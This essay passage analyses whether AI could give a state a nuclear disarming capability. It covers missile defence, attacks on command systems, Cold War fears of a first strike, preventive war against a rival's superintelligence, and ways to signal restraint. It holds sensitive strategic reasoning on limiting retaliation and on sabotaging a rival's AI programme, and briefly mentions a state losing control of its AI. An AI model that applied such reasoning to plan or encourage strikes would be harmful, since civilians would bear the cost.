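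Missile defence also cannot stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Besides the Poseidon torpedo, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that submarines could release nuclear-armed underwater drones near major ports, and he compared hiding bombs in enemy territory to Ukraine's smuggling of weapons deep into Russia to attack airfields. Suppose B has hidden two nuclear devices in A's cities, and each has a 50 percent chance of working. They add 1.0 to the average number of explosions, nearly twice the 0.54 that B's whole missile force contributes after a 99 percent effective strike. A's chance of suffering no explosions falls from 64 percent to 16 percent. Hidden bombs also endanger their owner, so they do badly at the first of Wohlstetter's six hurdles, safe operation in peacetime. Thieves or A's police might find them, and a discovery could start the war that B wanted to deter.

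A nuclear warhead can do great harm without reaching a city. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers how China might stop the United States from developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) alone. The most extreme option listed is to explode nuclear weapons high above the United States, where each would create an electromagnetic pulse that damages power grids and electronics over a wide area. Delaney thinks a few such explosions might be enough, and that the United States probably could not intercept every weapon if China launched several.

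Delaney's list also includes cyberattacks, conventional missile strikes, and sabotage by hired criminals who cut cables or damage grid connections. Those options concern data centres, but B could also use them in revenge. B might also use a biological weapon, which needs neither a missile nor a working NC3 system. Most cyberattacks and acts of sabotage would do far less harm than a nuclear explosion in a city, and A's lead in AI might help it defend its networks. An epidemic could be worse than several nuclear explosions. It might also spread back to B, but that risk would do less to restrain a government that has just suffered a nuclear attack.

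B could also retaliate against A's allies and overseas bases. Glaser and Fetter note that when the United States could have destroyed the vast majority of China's small long-range force, China still had mobile missiles that were much harder to destroy and could hit Japan, Taiwan and Guam. Whether A counts as immune in such a case depends on whether its government regards the loss of an allied city as serious harm to itself.

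Delaney defines a decisive strategic advantage as having a negligible chance of failing to achieve one's objectives against any rival, and an overwhelming strategic advantage as being able to achieve them at negligible cost to oneself. A state that wins a nuclear war but loses three cities has only a decisive advantage.

A must also account for other nuclear states, such as a State C. Every warhead that A fires at B is unavailable against C, and C would have good reason to disperse its forces once the attack on B began. If A attacked both and had a 64 percent chance of escaping retaliation from each, its chance of escaping both would be only 41 percent. C might also mistake the attack on B for an attack on itself. For example, American land-based missiles aimed at China would fly over Russia.

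A's own warheads could harm A through their effects on the climate. If A fires two at each launcher, there would be 200 nuclear explosions in B's territory, compared with an average of 2.7 in A's. Glaser and Fetter cite research on how a nuclear war in South Asia would affect maize and soybean harvests in the American Midwest, and write that such crop losses could put a billion people worldwide at risk of starvation. The soot in these studies comes mostly from burning cities, so attacks on remote silos and trucks should produce much less of it. Pimpale expects better guidance to allow very small warheads with little or no fallout, and estimates that they would kill tens of thousands of people, where older plans implied millions of deaths. If he is right, A would also do itself less harm.

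Finally, the formula has no term for time. A submarine can stay at sea for months, so A would have to remain protected long after the first hour. A's advantage could also disappear before A used it. Glaser and Fetter report RAND researchers' estimates of how many Chinese warheads would survive an American attack. With Chinese forces on low alert, the number rose from six in 2003 to between 15 and 27 in 2017. On high alert, it rose from 15 to between 41 and 72.

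During a long conventional war, however, time may favour A. In *The Limits of Damage Limitation*, an exchange of letters about Glaser and Fetter's article, Green, Long and colleagues (2017) point out that mobile-missile crews have to refuel, rest and coordinate with their support vehicles. These activities tend to require communication, which A can try to intercept. Radio silence can protect the crews for a few days, but it is much harder to keep up for months.

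### Immunity without a disarming strike

A would not need to destroy any of B's missiles on the ground if it had an extraordinarily good missile defence. If B fires 90 percent of its 300 warheads and A intercepts 99 percent of them, 2.7 arrive on average. The same number would arrive if A first destroyed 95 percent of B's launchers and then intercepted only 80 percent of the warheads B fired from the rest.

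Existing defences fall far short of this standard. The American system that Glaser and Fetter examined in 2016 was due to have 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Analysts often assume it would fire four or five at each incoming warhead, so it could engage about ten. The system's official goal was to stop each warhead more than 90 percent of the time. At exactly 90 percent, it would have a 35 percent chance of stopping all ten.

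The hardest technical problem is distinguishing the warhead from the objects travelling through space with it, which include decoys, fragments and the spent upper stage of the rocket. In a vacuum, they all follow similar paths. The attacker can make decoys look like warheads or warheads look like decoys. It can also attack the radars, or deliberately explode a warhead just beyond the interceptors' reach. According to Glaser and Fetter, a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would ionise a region about 440 kilometres across and disrupt radar tracking of anything behind it. AI might help to recognise decoys, but Winter-Levy points out that B could mislead it by staging deceptive missile tests when B expects A to be watching.

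Interceptors in orbit could hit missiles soon after launch, before the missiles release their warheads and decoys. President Trump's proposed Golden Dome defence would use them. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly like Golden Dome would cost about $1.2 trillion to build and run for 20 years, with space-based interceptors making up about 70 percent of its acquisition cost. The system would have 7,800 of these interceptors, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, but could engage only ten targets at once, because satellites in low orbit circle the Earth and most are too far from a given launch site at any moment to help. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes CBO's warning that a full-scale attack by a major power could overwhelm the system, and that "fully engage" does not mean "fully defeat."

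A defence with these limits would be nearly useless against B's intact force but much more useful after a first strike. If B fires 90 missiles at once, the defence can engage ten and the other 80 get past it. If A has already destroyed 95 percent of the launchers, B can fire only four or five missiles, and the defence can engage them all. B might therefore fear the defence even though it could not stop B's whole arsenal.

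Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, like Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan from the 1980s that the government dropped because of its cost. If AI cut costs tenfold, as he expects, the $1.2 trillion might buy 78,000 interceptors. If their capacity grew in proportion, they could engage 100 targets at once, as many as B has launchers. On paper, A could then defend against B's entire missile force. But A would have to launch the satellites in plain view, probably over several years. B could use that time to build more missiles or develop anti-satellite weapons.

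The other way for A to become immune without destroying B's forces is to disable B's NC3, which makes a launch less likely. Glaser and Fetter describe three ways in which China could preserve its ability to launch. It could keep its leaders and their communications out of reach, for example in aircraft or hidden command posts. It could authorise lower-ranking officers in advance to launch. Or it could launch on warning, before A destroys anything. They think China could do all three, though none would be easy. Advance authority also makes an unauthorised launch more likely.

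Green and Long think that Glaser and Fetter make this sound too simple. The sensors that follow mobile missiles can also follow mobile command posts, and authoritarian governments in particular may be afraid to give their officers the power to launch. The Soviet leadership abhorred the idea, and its procedures required at least three members of the high command to authorise the release of nuclear weapons and two generals to generate portions of the launch code. A system that depends on so few people and codes is an attractive target. Green and Long add that the United States apparently developed electronic methods of disabling Soviet command systems during the Cold War, and that cyberattack has probably created more ways to do this since.

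This route leaves B's weapons intact, so a failure would be very damaging for A. Suppose A has a 90 percent chance of blocking every launch order and a 10 percent chance of blocking none. If the attempt fails, B fires 270 warheads, and 54 get past a defence that stops 80 percent. A is far more likely to escape retaliation this way than by destroying 95 percent of B's launchers, which gave it an 11 percent chance, but it would suffer about 20 times as much damage if the attempt failed. To make a success permanent, A would still have to destroy or capture the weapons.

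A would also have little basis for its 90 percent estimate. It could not test its malware on B's real networks without risking discovery, so it would have to use a model of them, which would be only as accurate as A's intelligence about some of B's best-guarded secrets. Winter-Levy adds that such an operation would probably need continuous access to B's systems beforehand, which B might interpret as the beginning of an attack. Delaney notes that a state can disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Delaney also considers a more speculative method, in which tiny drones set off small explosions to jam the launch mechanisms, and expects it might still leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

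### How much harm deters

Suppose A can reliably limit retaliation to two or three warheads. McGeorge Bundy, who was national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought that even one would deter any real political leader. In a 1969 article that Glaser and Fetter quote, he wrote that leaders would recognise in advance that bringing one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities was "a catastrophic blunder." Ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history." He wrote that think-tank analysts who set acceptable losses in the tens of millions were living in an unreal world.

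The political scientist Robert Jervis and other theorists of the "nuclear revolution" argue that once each side can devastate the other after absorbing an attack, it matters little which has more weapons left. Winter-Levy describes this as the dominant view among academics. Its adherents would not be impressed if AI enabled the United States to destroy 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons, because the remaining 10 percent would still be devastating.

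Wohlstetter was less sure that a few bombs would be enough. Replying to Rovere's example of ten American bombers, he wrote that even if all ten bombs arrived, a modest civil defence programme could keep the damage to Soviet cities "within tolerable limits." He also compared the harm a few surviving bombers might do with what Russia had suffered in the past. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War, and its government had survived. Bundy had American presidents chiefly in mind, though he extended the claim to Soviet leaders. If Wohlstetter was right, the same ten bombs might deter one government but not another.

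In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, defined "assured destruction" as the ability to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry in retaliation. Officials calculated that 200 one-megaton warheads would be enough. Glaser and Fetter explain that the percentages largely reflected diminishing returns, since further warheads would add little after the first 200 had destroyed the biggest targets. McNamara's figures therefore indicate when buying more weapons stops being worthwhile, but they are poor evidence of how much harm it takes to deter anyone.

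Even the physical side of the calculation was unreliable, because it counted damage from blast and left out fire, which can spread over a larger area. In later estimates that included fire, 70 one-megaton warheads could kill 20 percent of the Soviet population, and 40 could kill 20 percent of Americans. None of these estimates fully covers what happens to survivors when power, transport and food supplies fail.

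### Whether limiting the damage is worth it

Many officials have held that some catastrophes are much worse than others, and that a government that cannot prevent one should still try to limit the damage. According to Winter-Levy, this has long been American policy, and its supporters see a huge difference between losing two American cities and losing 20. They also hope that an enemy who believes the United States can limit the damage will take American threats more seriously.

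Glaser and Fetter accept that the difference between losing two cities and losing 20 is real, but think that people often draw the wrong conclusion from it. They cite a memorandum to President Johnson in which Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, wrote that if the United States could reduce its losses from 120 million dead to between 10 and 40 million, the Soviets would "lose their deterrent." Glaser and Fetter ask what a president would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million American lives that he would not do at the risk of 120 million. A war with the lower death toll would be much less terrible, but it's hard to think of anything that would make a president choose it over peace.

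They attribute the mistake to confusing two decisions. A leader considering whether to start a war compares the likely losses from war with those from staying at peace, so fairly limited retaliation may be enough to deter. A leader who thinks a massive attack is already on its way, or soon will be, must choose between striking first, with certain retaliation from whatever survives, and waiting, with the risk of suffering the full attack. Losing two cities instead of 20 could then be a reason to strike, even for a leader who would never have started the war.

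Glaser and Fetter give a range for what would count as a meaningful reduction. The lower end is ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities. They calculate that ten 200-kiloton warheads on the centres of the ten largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of the country's GDP. The upper end is 40 "equivalent megatons," a unit that allows for the fact that the area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its explosive power. A 300-kiloton warhead counts as about 0.45. If B's warheads are of this size, the 2.7 that arrive in the running example amount to about 1.2 equivalent megatons, well below the range. A has therefore limited the damage very successfully by Glaser and Fetter's standard, even though its leaders have made a catastrophic blunder by Bundy's.

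Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, objects to any such threshold. In his contribution to *The Limits of Damage Limitation*, he argues that damage is a matter of degree and that any president would want to save as much of the country as possible. He writes that denying this would require considering millions of American lives unimportant. He thinks the United States should accept that China can retaliate, but keep a larger arsenal and whatever ability it has to reduce the harm.

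Glaser and Fetter reply that saving lives in a ruined country, where survivors face famine and disease, is worth less than saving them in the country as it is now, and that the money could save lives elsewhere. They put more weight on the objection that trying to limit the damage makes nuclear war more likely. China might fire early for fear of losing its weapons, and the United States might attack early to avoid missing its chance.

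Expected harm is the probability of war multiplied by the damage it would cause. A programme that cuts losses from 20 cities to two therefore reduces expected harm unless it makes war at least ten times as likely. If it cuts the damage by only 5 percent, the benefit is cancelled when the probability of war rises by just over 5 percent, for instance from 1 in 1,000 to 1.053 in 1,000. Kroenig is right that there is no magic threshold, but that does not make every reduction worth pursuing. His argument is strongest where the reduction is large, so it depends heavily on how much damage the United States could prevent.

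Glaser and Fetter's estimate for 2016 assumed that China had about 25 mobile missiles, each with one warhead, and that all of them would survive an American attack in a crisis. With 80 percent reliability, 20 launch successfully. The United States fires two interceptors at each warhead, and each interceptor has a 30 percent chance of success, so about half the warheads get through. That leaves ten, the lower end of the range. If China uses decoys and attacks the tracking radars, nearly all 20 arrive. Glaser and Fetter expected China to have about 100 mobile missiles by 2030, which could deliver around 36 equivalent megatons, close to the upper end. China's missile force has since grown into the hundreds.

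Green and Long accuse Glaser and Fetter of the "fallacy of the last move," which means ending the analysis with China's countermeasure as though the United States could not respond to it. For example, sensors that compare many wavelengths of light might tell a decoy from a real launcher. Tunnels hide launchers, but their entrances become fixed targets once American intelligence has found them. Green and Long conclude that it is hard to tell who would win a long competition. They also argue that even an unreliable ability to limit damage is worth having, since it is enough for China to believe that this ability would make the United States more willing to gamble in desperate circumstances.

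Glaser and Fetter agree in their reply that there are counters to the countermeasures, and counters to those. They still expect China to keep its deterrent, because it is richer and more technologically capable relative to the United States than the Soviet Union was. War on the Rocks' *Two Myths about Counterforce* takes a similar view of China and Russia, and recommends that the United States stop targeting their nuclear forces, command systems and leaders. A large AI lead could change the debate because this forecast assumes that China can keep up, whereas in Pimpale's scenario only the leader's costs fall. If that happened, the reductions in damage might be large enough for Kroenig's argument to apply. Glaser and Fetter's worry about early use would also become more serious, because B would have more to fear.

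In the running example, A's chance of being immune to retaliation depends heavily on the limit that its government sets. The table gives the chance that retaliation stays within that limit if 90 percent of B's surviving launchers fire and A has an independent 80 percent chance of intercepting each warhead.

| Most warheads A's government will accept | If A destroys 95% of launchers | If A destroys 99% of launchers |
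|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 64% |
| Two | 52% | 96% |
| Nine | over 99% | over 99% |

At 95 percent, the attack will probably fail if A's leaders cannot accept the loss of a single city, and will almost certainly succeed if they can accept the loss of nine. Better sensors or interceptors would change the percentages, but which row applies depends on a political judgement about how many lost cities are acceptable. Without that judgement, "B cannot deter A" does not follow from "A can destroy most of B's weapons." The judgement may change with the circumstances. A president at peace would compare losing two or three cities with losing none. A president convinced that B was about to fire everything would compare those losses with the 54 warheads that would otherwise get through, and might order an attack that would have been unacceptable in peacetime.

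## Being believed able to disarm a rival

State B never learns the true odds that State A's attack would succeed. B's generals estimate them from satellite photographs, spies' reports, budgets and speeches, and deploy their missiles accordingly. If the estimate is wrong, B may feel safe when it could lose nearly everything, or panic over an attack that A could not carry out.

Suppose the capability in question is destroying 99 percent of B's launchers, and A's own leaders know whether they have it.

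| Can A do it? | Does B believe it? | Deterrence | Arms racing | Danger in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | B's threat to retaliate is weak, and B knows it | B builds, hides and disperses as fast as it can | High, because B may fire early to avoid losing its weapons |
| Yes | No | B's threat is weak, but B relies on it | Little, until B finds out | B may take risks it would otherwise avoid, and A can strike by surprise |
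| No | Yes | B's threat still restrains A, but B doubts it | As fast as if the capability were real | High, because B may fire early for no good reason |
| No | No | B's threat restrains A, and B trusts it | Least | Lowest |

If A really can disarm B, firing early at least lets B use weapons it would otherwise lose, but if A cannot, B starts a nuclear war to escape a threat that did not exist.

### Cold War beliefs about disarming strikes

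In the late 1970s many Americans thought the Soviet Union was about to acquire a partial disarming capability. It was adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles, and Americans who discussed the threat often assumed that 210 of its 1,400 missiles could soon destroy about 90 percent of the American ones. Commentators warned of a "window of vulnerability" lasting until new American missiles arrived. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) compared these estimates with documents from Soviet archives.

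American intelligence had overestimated Soviet accuracy. It estimated that the newest missiles would land half their warheads within 220 to 280 metres of the target, whereas Soviet planners, using their own flight tests, expected 350 to 400 metres. In 1981 American intelligence calculated that two warheads per silo would destroy 75 to 80 percent of the hardened American silos. If 78 percent is right for an accuracy of 250 metres, the standard formula gives only about 48 percent at 380 metres. Out of 1,000 American missiles, about 520 would survive instead of 220. According to Podvig's reconstruction, the Soviet Union had barely reached the capability by 1991 that American intelligence thought it had a decade earlier.

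Even the attack Americans feared would have left their submarines and bombers largely untouched, and the surviving forces could have destroyed more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy. The fear still helped cause a large American build-up, including the MX land-based missile, the Trident II submarine missile and eventually the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme.

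Those programmes alarmed Soviet leaders, who had better grounds for worry. *Red Glare* (Long, 2018) describes Soviet calculations that by the mid-1990s, once the American build-up was complete, Soviet retaliation after an American first strike might hit only 100 targets in the United States. A modestly effective missile defence could halve that number, and a highly effective one could bring it below ten. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, concluded in 1981 that the Americans wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without starting a war.

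American officials did little to calm these fears. In 1986 the Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* concluded that a reasonable reader of official American statements would infer that the US Navy meant to hunt Soviet missile submarines. Soviet commanders also judged American intentions by the weapons deployed. Former Soviet officials told interviewers that American missile deployments had convinced the high command that the missile fields were first-strike weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

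Historians disagree about how close this fear came to causing a war. Business Insider describes a declassified report on VRYAN, a Soviet computer model that compared Soviet strength with American strength. A score of 60 meant that the Soviet Union was strong enough to prevent an American first strike. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security, and according to the report, a pre-emptive attack would follow within weeks. In November 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, some Soviet nuclear forces went on combat alert while the chief of the general staff monitored the exercise. The National Security Archive (2018) finds no evidence that a launch was imminent, and Simon Miles treats the near-war as a myth in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. Good evidence shows that Soviet leaders doubted their ability to retaliate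 after a first strike, but the evidence that they were about to act on this doubt is much weaker.

They did respond by planning new weapons. Long lists decoys, anti-satellite weapons, underwater missiles and nuclear-powered cruise missiles, and traces the unusual weapons President Putin unveiled in 2018, including the Poseidon torpedo, to these ideas. According to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, Long's co-author Brendan Green thinks such competition for advantage is rational because nuclear stalemate is more fragile than the theorists of the nuclear revolution suppose. Long adds that today's American missile defences are very modest, but that Russians worry about what the United States might build over a long competition. Explaining the limits of existing interceptors is therefore unlikely to reassure them.

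### AI that only has to seem effective

In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops where nuclear and AI specialists discussed how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. Geist and Lohn (2018) drew on these workshops in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* and stated the problem early and clearly, writing that a system for tracking and targeting missile launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing." They thought a nearly effective system might be even more dangerous than one that worked.

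RAND's earlier modelling of attacks on mobile launchers helps explain why. A truck can move while a missile is in flight, so even an attacker with good tracking would need about three 475-kiloton warheads per truck if a submarine fired them from ten minutes away. An attacker firing nuclear cruise missiles from nearby would need only one or two per truck. If the flight took only a few minutes, conventional weapons might be enough, and a threat to use those is easier to believe. A would therefore have to station weapons close to B's borders, where B could see them. Each opportunity to attack would last only minutes, which would press A to use it and B to fire first. A system that obviously failed would not create this pressure. Geist and Lohn suggest that the two sides could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance from mobile launchers, which inspectors could verify without examining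 any software.

The participants disagreed about whether the tracking would work. In the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists thought that AI could find and target a rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on training neural networks to produce convincing fakes, thought that the rival could always fool the AI. The groups were small, but the split matters because the officials who judge whether B's missiles are safe are more likely to be nuclear specialists than experts on deceiving neural networks.

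Fear of this kind can also lead B to deploy more dangerous weapons. Around 2000, Russia planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. According to Geist and Lohn, it reinvested in the silo-based type because it worried that the mobile missiles might not survive. The new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, carries many warheads. A Sarmat silo would probably not survive a first strike, so Russian leaders would be under pressure to launch during an attack, or before one.

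*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* later added an account of how belief changes over time. It distinguishes "hype periods", when people think a technology works better than it does, from "trust gaps", when it works better than they think. The article is mainly about the people who use a system, but a rival can make the same mistakes. B may fear a capability that A lacks during a hype period, or overlook one that A has during a trust gap. The article also argues that states confident in their second strike are less likely to use AI in risky ways, such as fully automating early warning. If so, B's fear of A's AI could lead B to automate more of its own launch procedures.

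The technology that countries fear has also changed. In 2018 Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside as having little relevance to nuclear strategy, reasoning that it would either save humanity or destroy it. Much of the recent debate is about what rivals would do if they thought one country was about to build superintelligence.

### The problem of proof

To benefit from B's fear, A has to give B a reason to be afraid. Demonstrating a capability would do that, but might also show B which weaknesses to fix. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks the country. The machine works, but it deters nobody because the Soviet Union has not yet told anyone about it.

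Some military capabilities depend on the enemy not knowing about them. In the 1960s, American leaders kept their tracking of Soviet submarines secret because they feared that the Soviet navy would otherwise make its submarines quieter. When a spy ring revealed the tracking, the Soviet navy took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover some of the ability it had lost. Even a small fix by B can ruin A's chance of destroying every launcher. A could instead announce that it can find B's launchers and refuse to explain how, but it would say the same thing if it were bluffing.

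In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2019) found that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could replace it and if they doubt that the rival can respond. Their earlier *Invisible Doomsday Machines* gives an example of each extreme. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING, which would have interfered with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. It was valuable and probably easy to counter, so the Americans kept it secret. In 1983, however, they revealed their interception of Soviet air defence radio in order to expose Soviet lies about the shooting down of a Korean airliner. They had other ways to get similar information, and changing the radio procedures would have been expensive for the slow-moving Soviet bureaucracy.

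A state can sometimes have both benefits, at least for a while. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked, while feeding it false information about how they worked. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach more generally, and adds that secrecy can also make a weapon less effective, since crews who never practise with it in realistic conditions may use it badly. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, discusses using partial revelation to make a rival spend money on countermeasures to something it only half understands.

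Suppose A's secret is software that finds trucks in the images and radio intercepts it already collects. To prove it works, A might give B's ambassador a list of where each truck was parked last Tuesday. B could check the list, so it would be far more convincing than a speech. B would not know whether the information came from a photograph, a radio signal or a traitor, and might spend years investigating the wrong one. But many of its remedies would work against all three, such as changing its patrol routes, moving the trucks more often and keeping its radios off.

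Green and Long's two tests conflict here. A could retrain its software to use other clues, which reduces what it would lose by revealing the list, but B's remedies would be cheap and quick, which increases that loss. The list would also prove less than B might fear, because it would not show that A could follow a truck until a warhead lands.

A cannot hide an ocean full of sensors or a large constellation of interceptors, so B would start to worry long before they worked. This prolongs the stage that Geist and Lohn considered especially dangerous, when a system is nearly effective.

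B can also see A's general progress in AI, because companies sell their models and publicise their achievements, but it has to guess what A's military has done with the technology. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

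### Preventive war and sabotage

If B expects A to be able to disarm it soon, B may decide to act while it still can. A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects a rival to be stronger later. Robert Powell's 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem* gives the standard explanation. Two states can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war. But if one is about to become much stronger, it will be able to demand better terms later, and it cannot convincingly promise not to. War can then break out even if neither side is mistaken.

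Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100 a year for ten years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all of it, but the war destroys a fifth of its value. Each side therefore expects 40 a year, or 400 in total. Splitting it equally without fighting would give each 500. But suppose A will become dominant after the first year and will then leave B only 10 a year. Even if A lets B have the whole 100 in the first year, B gets only 190 in total from peace, so it fights. Both do worse than they would have by splitting equally, and both could see this in advance.

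Now suppose B is unsure whether A will become dominant. If A does not, B gets 100 in the first year and 50 a year after that, or 550 in total. B prefers war if it thinks A is more than about 42 percent likely to become dominant, whatever the true likelihood.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states communicate in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

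MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but B has to act on a forecast, before the dangerous system exists, rather than retaliate after an unmistakable attack. It might sabotage an AI that could never have threatened its missiles, or ignore one that could. Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, American superintelligence could take China by surprise, and the threat of sabotage would not have deterred its development.

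B may also fear something other than a threat to its nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a lesser "subnuclear dominance," in which cyberweapons or advanced drones let one state subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence. It also describes the danger that the leading state loses control of its AI. As precedents for preventive action, it mentions that Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these cases are better evidence that people consider preventive war than that governments choose it.

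Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three premises and gives a probability for each. The first, at about 70 percent, is that China "will expect to be near-totally disempowered" if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything similar. Near-total disempowerment would mean that the Communist Party had fallen or that China was no longer a great power. The 70 percent is Delaney's confidence in a prediction about what China will expect, not an estimate of the United States' chance of disarming China. Delaney doubts that an attack would disable every Chinese weapon, and counts this against the premise.

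The second premise is that China, if it expected this, would delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage. The third is that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. Delaney gives each of these two about 60 percent, so the chance that all three premises hold is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. Effective sabotage requires only the first two, so its chance is roughly 40 percent.

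Burdette and colleagues at RAND think war is much less likely. Patell and Guest compare published views on the risk of preventive conflict, and put Burdette and colleagues' *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025) at the low extreme and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high one. Delaney's estimate is compatible with a low risk of war, because cyberattacks or hired criminals cutting cables could be enough to satisfy the second premise. Delaney expects China to start with such measures and considers missile strikes and nuclear explosions much less likely. China's leaders would have to fear a future American AI more than the immediate risk of nuclear retaliation to go that far.

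### Promises of restraint

A might be able to persuade B not to act by showing restraint. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this. By "restraint" they mean deciding not to threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling," even if U.S. AI would make it easy. They take their definition of a decisive strategic advantage from a forthcoming paper by Coates: the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power, and to keep that position indefinitely. They say it is not at all clear that AI could provide this, but a rival's fear of it could still cause a war.

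A rival may doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it to trample others. If B thinks each of the three is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, multiplying these probabilities gives a 51 percent chance of being trampled. That is above the 42 percent at which B would fight in the earlier example. If A's assurances lower only the last probability, from 80 to 60 percent, the total falls to 38 percent and B holds back. If B were certain of the first two, A would have to bring the third below 42 percent. B may also expect to catch up in AI within a few years, in which case it would need to trust A only until then.

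#### Signals that cost something

Words alone are weak evidence, because an aggressive state would say the same things as a peaceful one. Patell and Guest therefore model costly signals with a simple game. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and state B does not know which. A sends a signal, and B decides whether to attack. If B waits, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

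Spending money now, whatever happens later, does not help A show that it is restrained. Suppose a preventive war would cost A 10, and an aggressive A would gain 50 from exploiting B. A restrained A would spend up to 10 to avoid the war, but an aggressive A would spend up to 60, because it would also gain the 50. Any amount large enough to stop an aggressive A from pretending to be restrained would therefore be too much for a restrained A to spend. Spending in instalments, such as on the upkeep of a foreign base, fails for the same reason.

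A signal can work if what A loses depends on what it does later. A government can make a public promise that voters and allies will punish it for breaking. If the punishment outweighs the 50 that A would gain, even an aggressive A keeps the promise, and B does not need to know which kind of state it is facing. A can also give something up in advance and recover it through good behaviour. For example, another country could house many of A's AI chips, which A would use remotely but lose if it attacked B.

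All of this depends on the penalty for breaking the promise being larger than the gain, and a decisive advantage would change that. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if they benefit. Other states' disapproval matters less to a country that no longer needs them. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial once AI has made the economy many times larger. A might also be able to seize back its chips, although it would have to attack B and the host country at the same time.

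Intentions can change too, which they call the type shift problem. A new president might be more aggressive, or the same president might become so once dominance was within reach. In their model, B holds back only if

p ≤ c / V

where p is the chance that a restrained A becomes aggressive, c is what a preventive war would cost B, and V is what B would lose if A trampled it. In the example of the divided prize, war costs B 150 and being trampled costs it 360, which gives the same limit of 42 percent. A government that valued its survival at 20 times the cost of war would attack if p were above 5 percent.

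The formula applies to fewer cases than the paper's appendix suggests. The appendix applies it to a promise whose penalty is already large enough to restrain an aggressive A. But that penalty would also restrain A if it became aggressive later, so the change would not matter. The formula is relevant if the penalty is too small, or if A's desire for dominance grows until the penalty no longer outweighs it.

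#### Removing the option

Instead of relying on incentives, A could make itself unable to trample B, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. A might build AI that lacks the relevant abilities, such as the ability to design new superweapons, or AI that has them but refuses to use them to trample B, no matter who asks.

They identify serious difficulties with both. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. B would have to verify both that the systems it knows about are safe and that A has no secret ones, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. An AI that refuses to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that A's engineers turn into weapons. It might also help build a successor without the restriction. Preventing that would mean locking in an AI's behaviour over many generations, which could make mistakes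 very hard to correct.

Some of the more speculative proposals restrict weapons instead. "Active shields" would be weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, although either side might try to fake or hide evidence of an attack. Automatic degradation would disable some of A's key assets if sensors detected a first strike by A. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a loose precedent, because it provided for United Nations sanctions to return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

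The United States could soon begin some more modest measures. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI models should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, reduce the secrecy around weapons developed with AI, and give Congress more control over decisions to use force. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. A law with those limits might not cover a disarming strike by automated weapons, which might be over in an hour.

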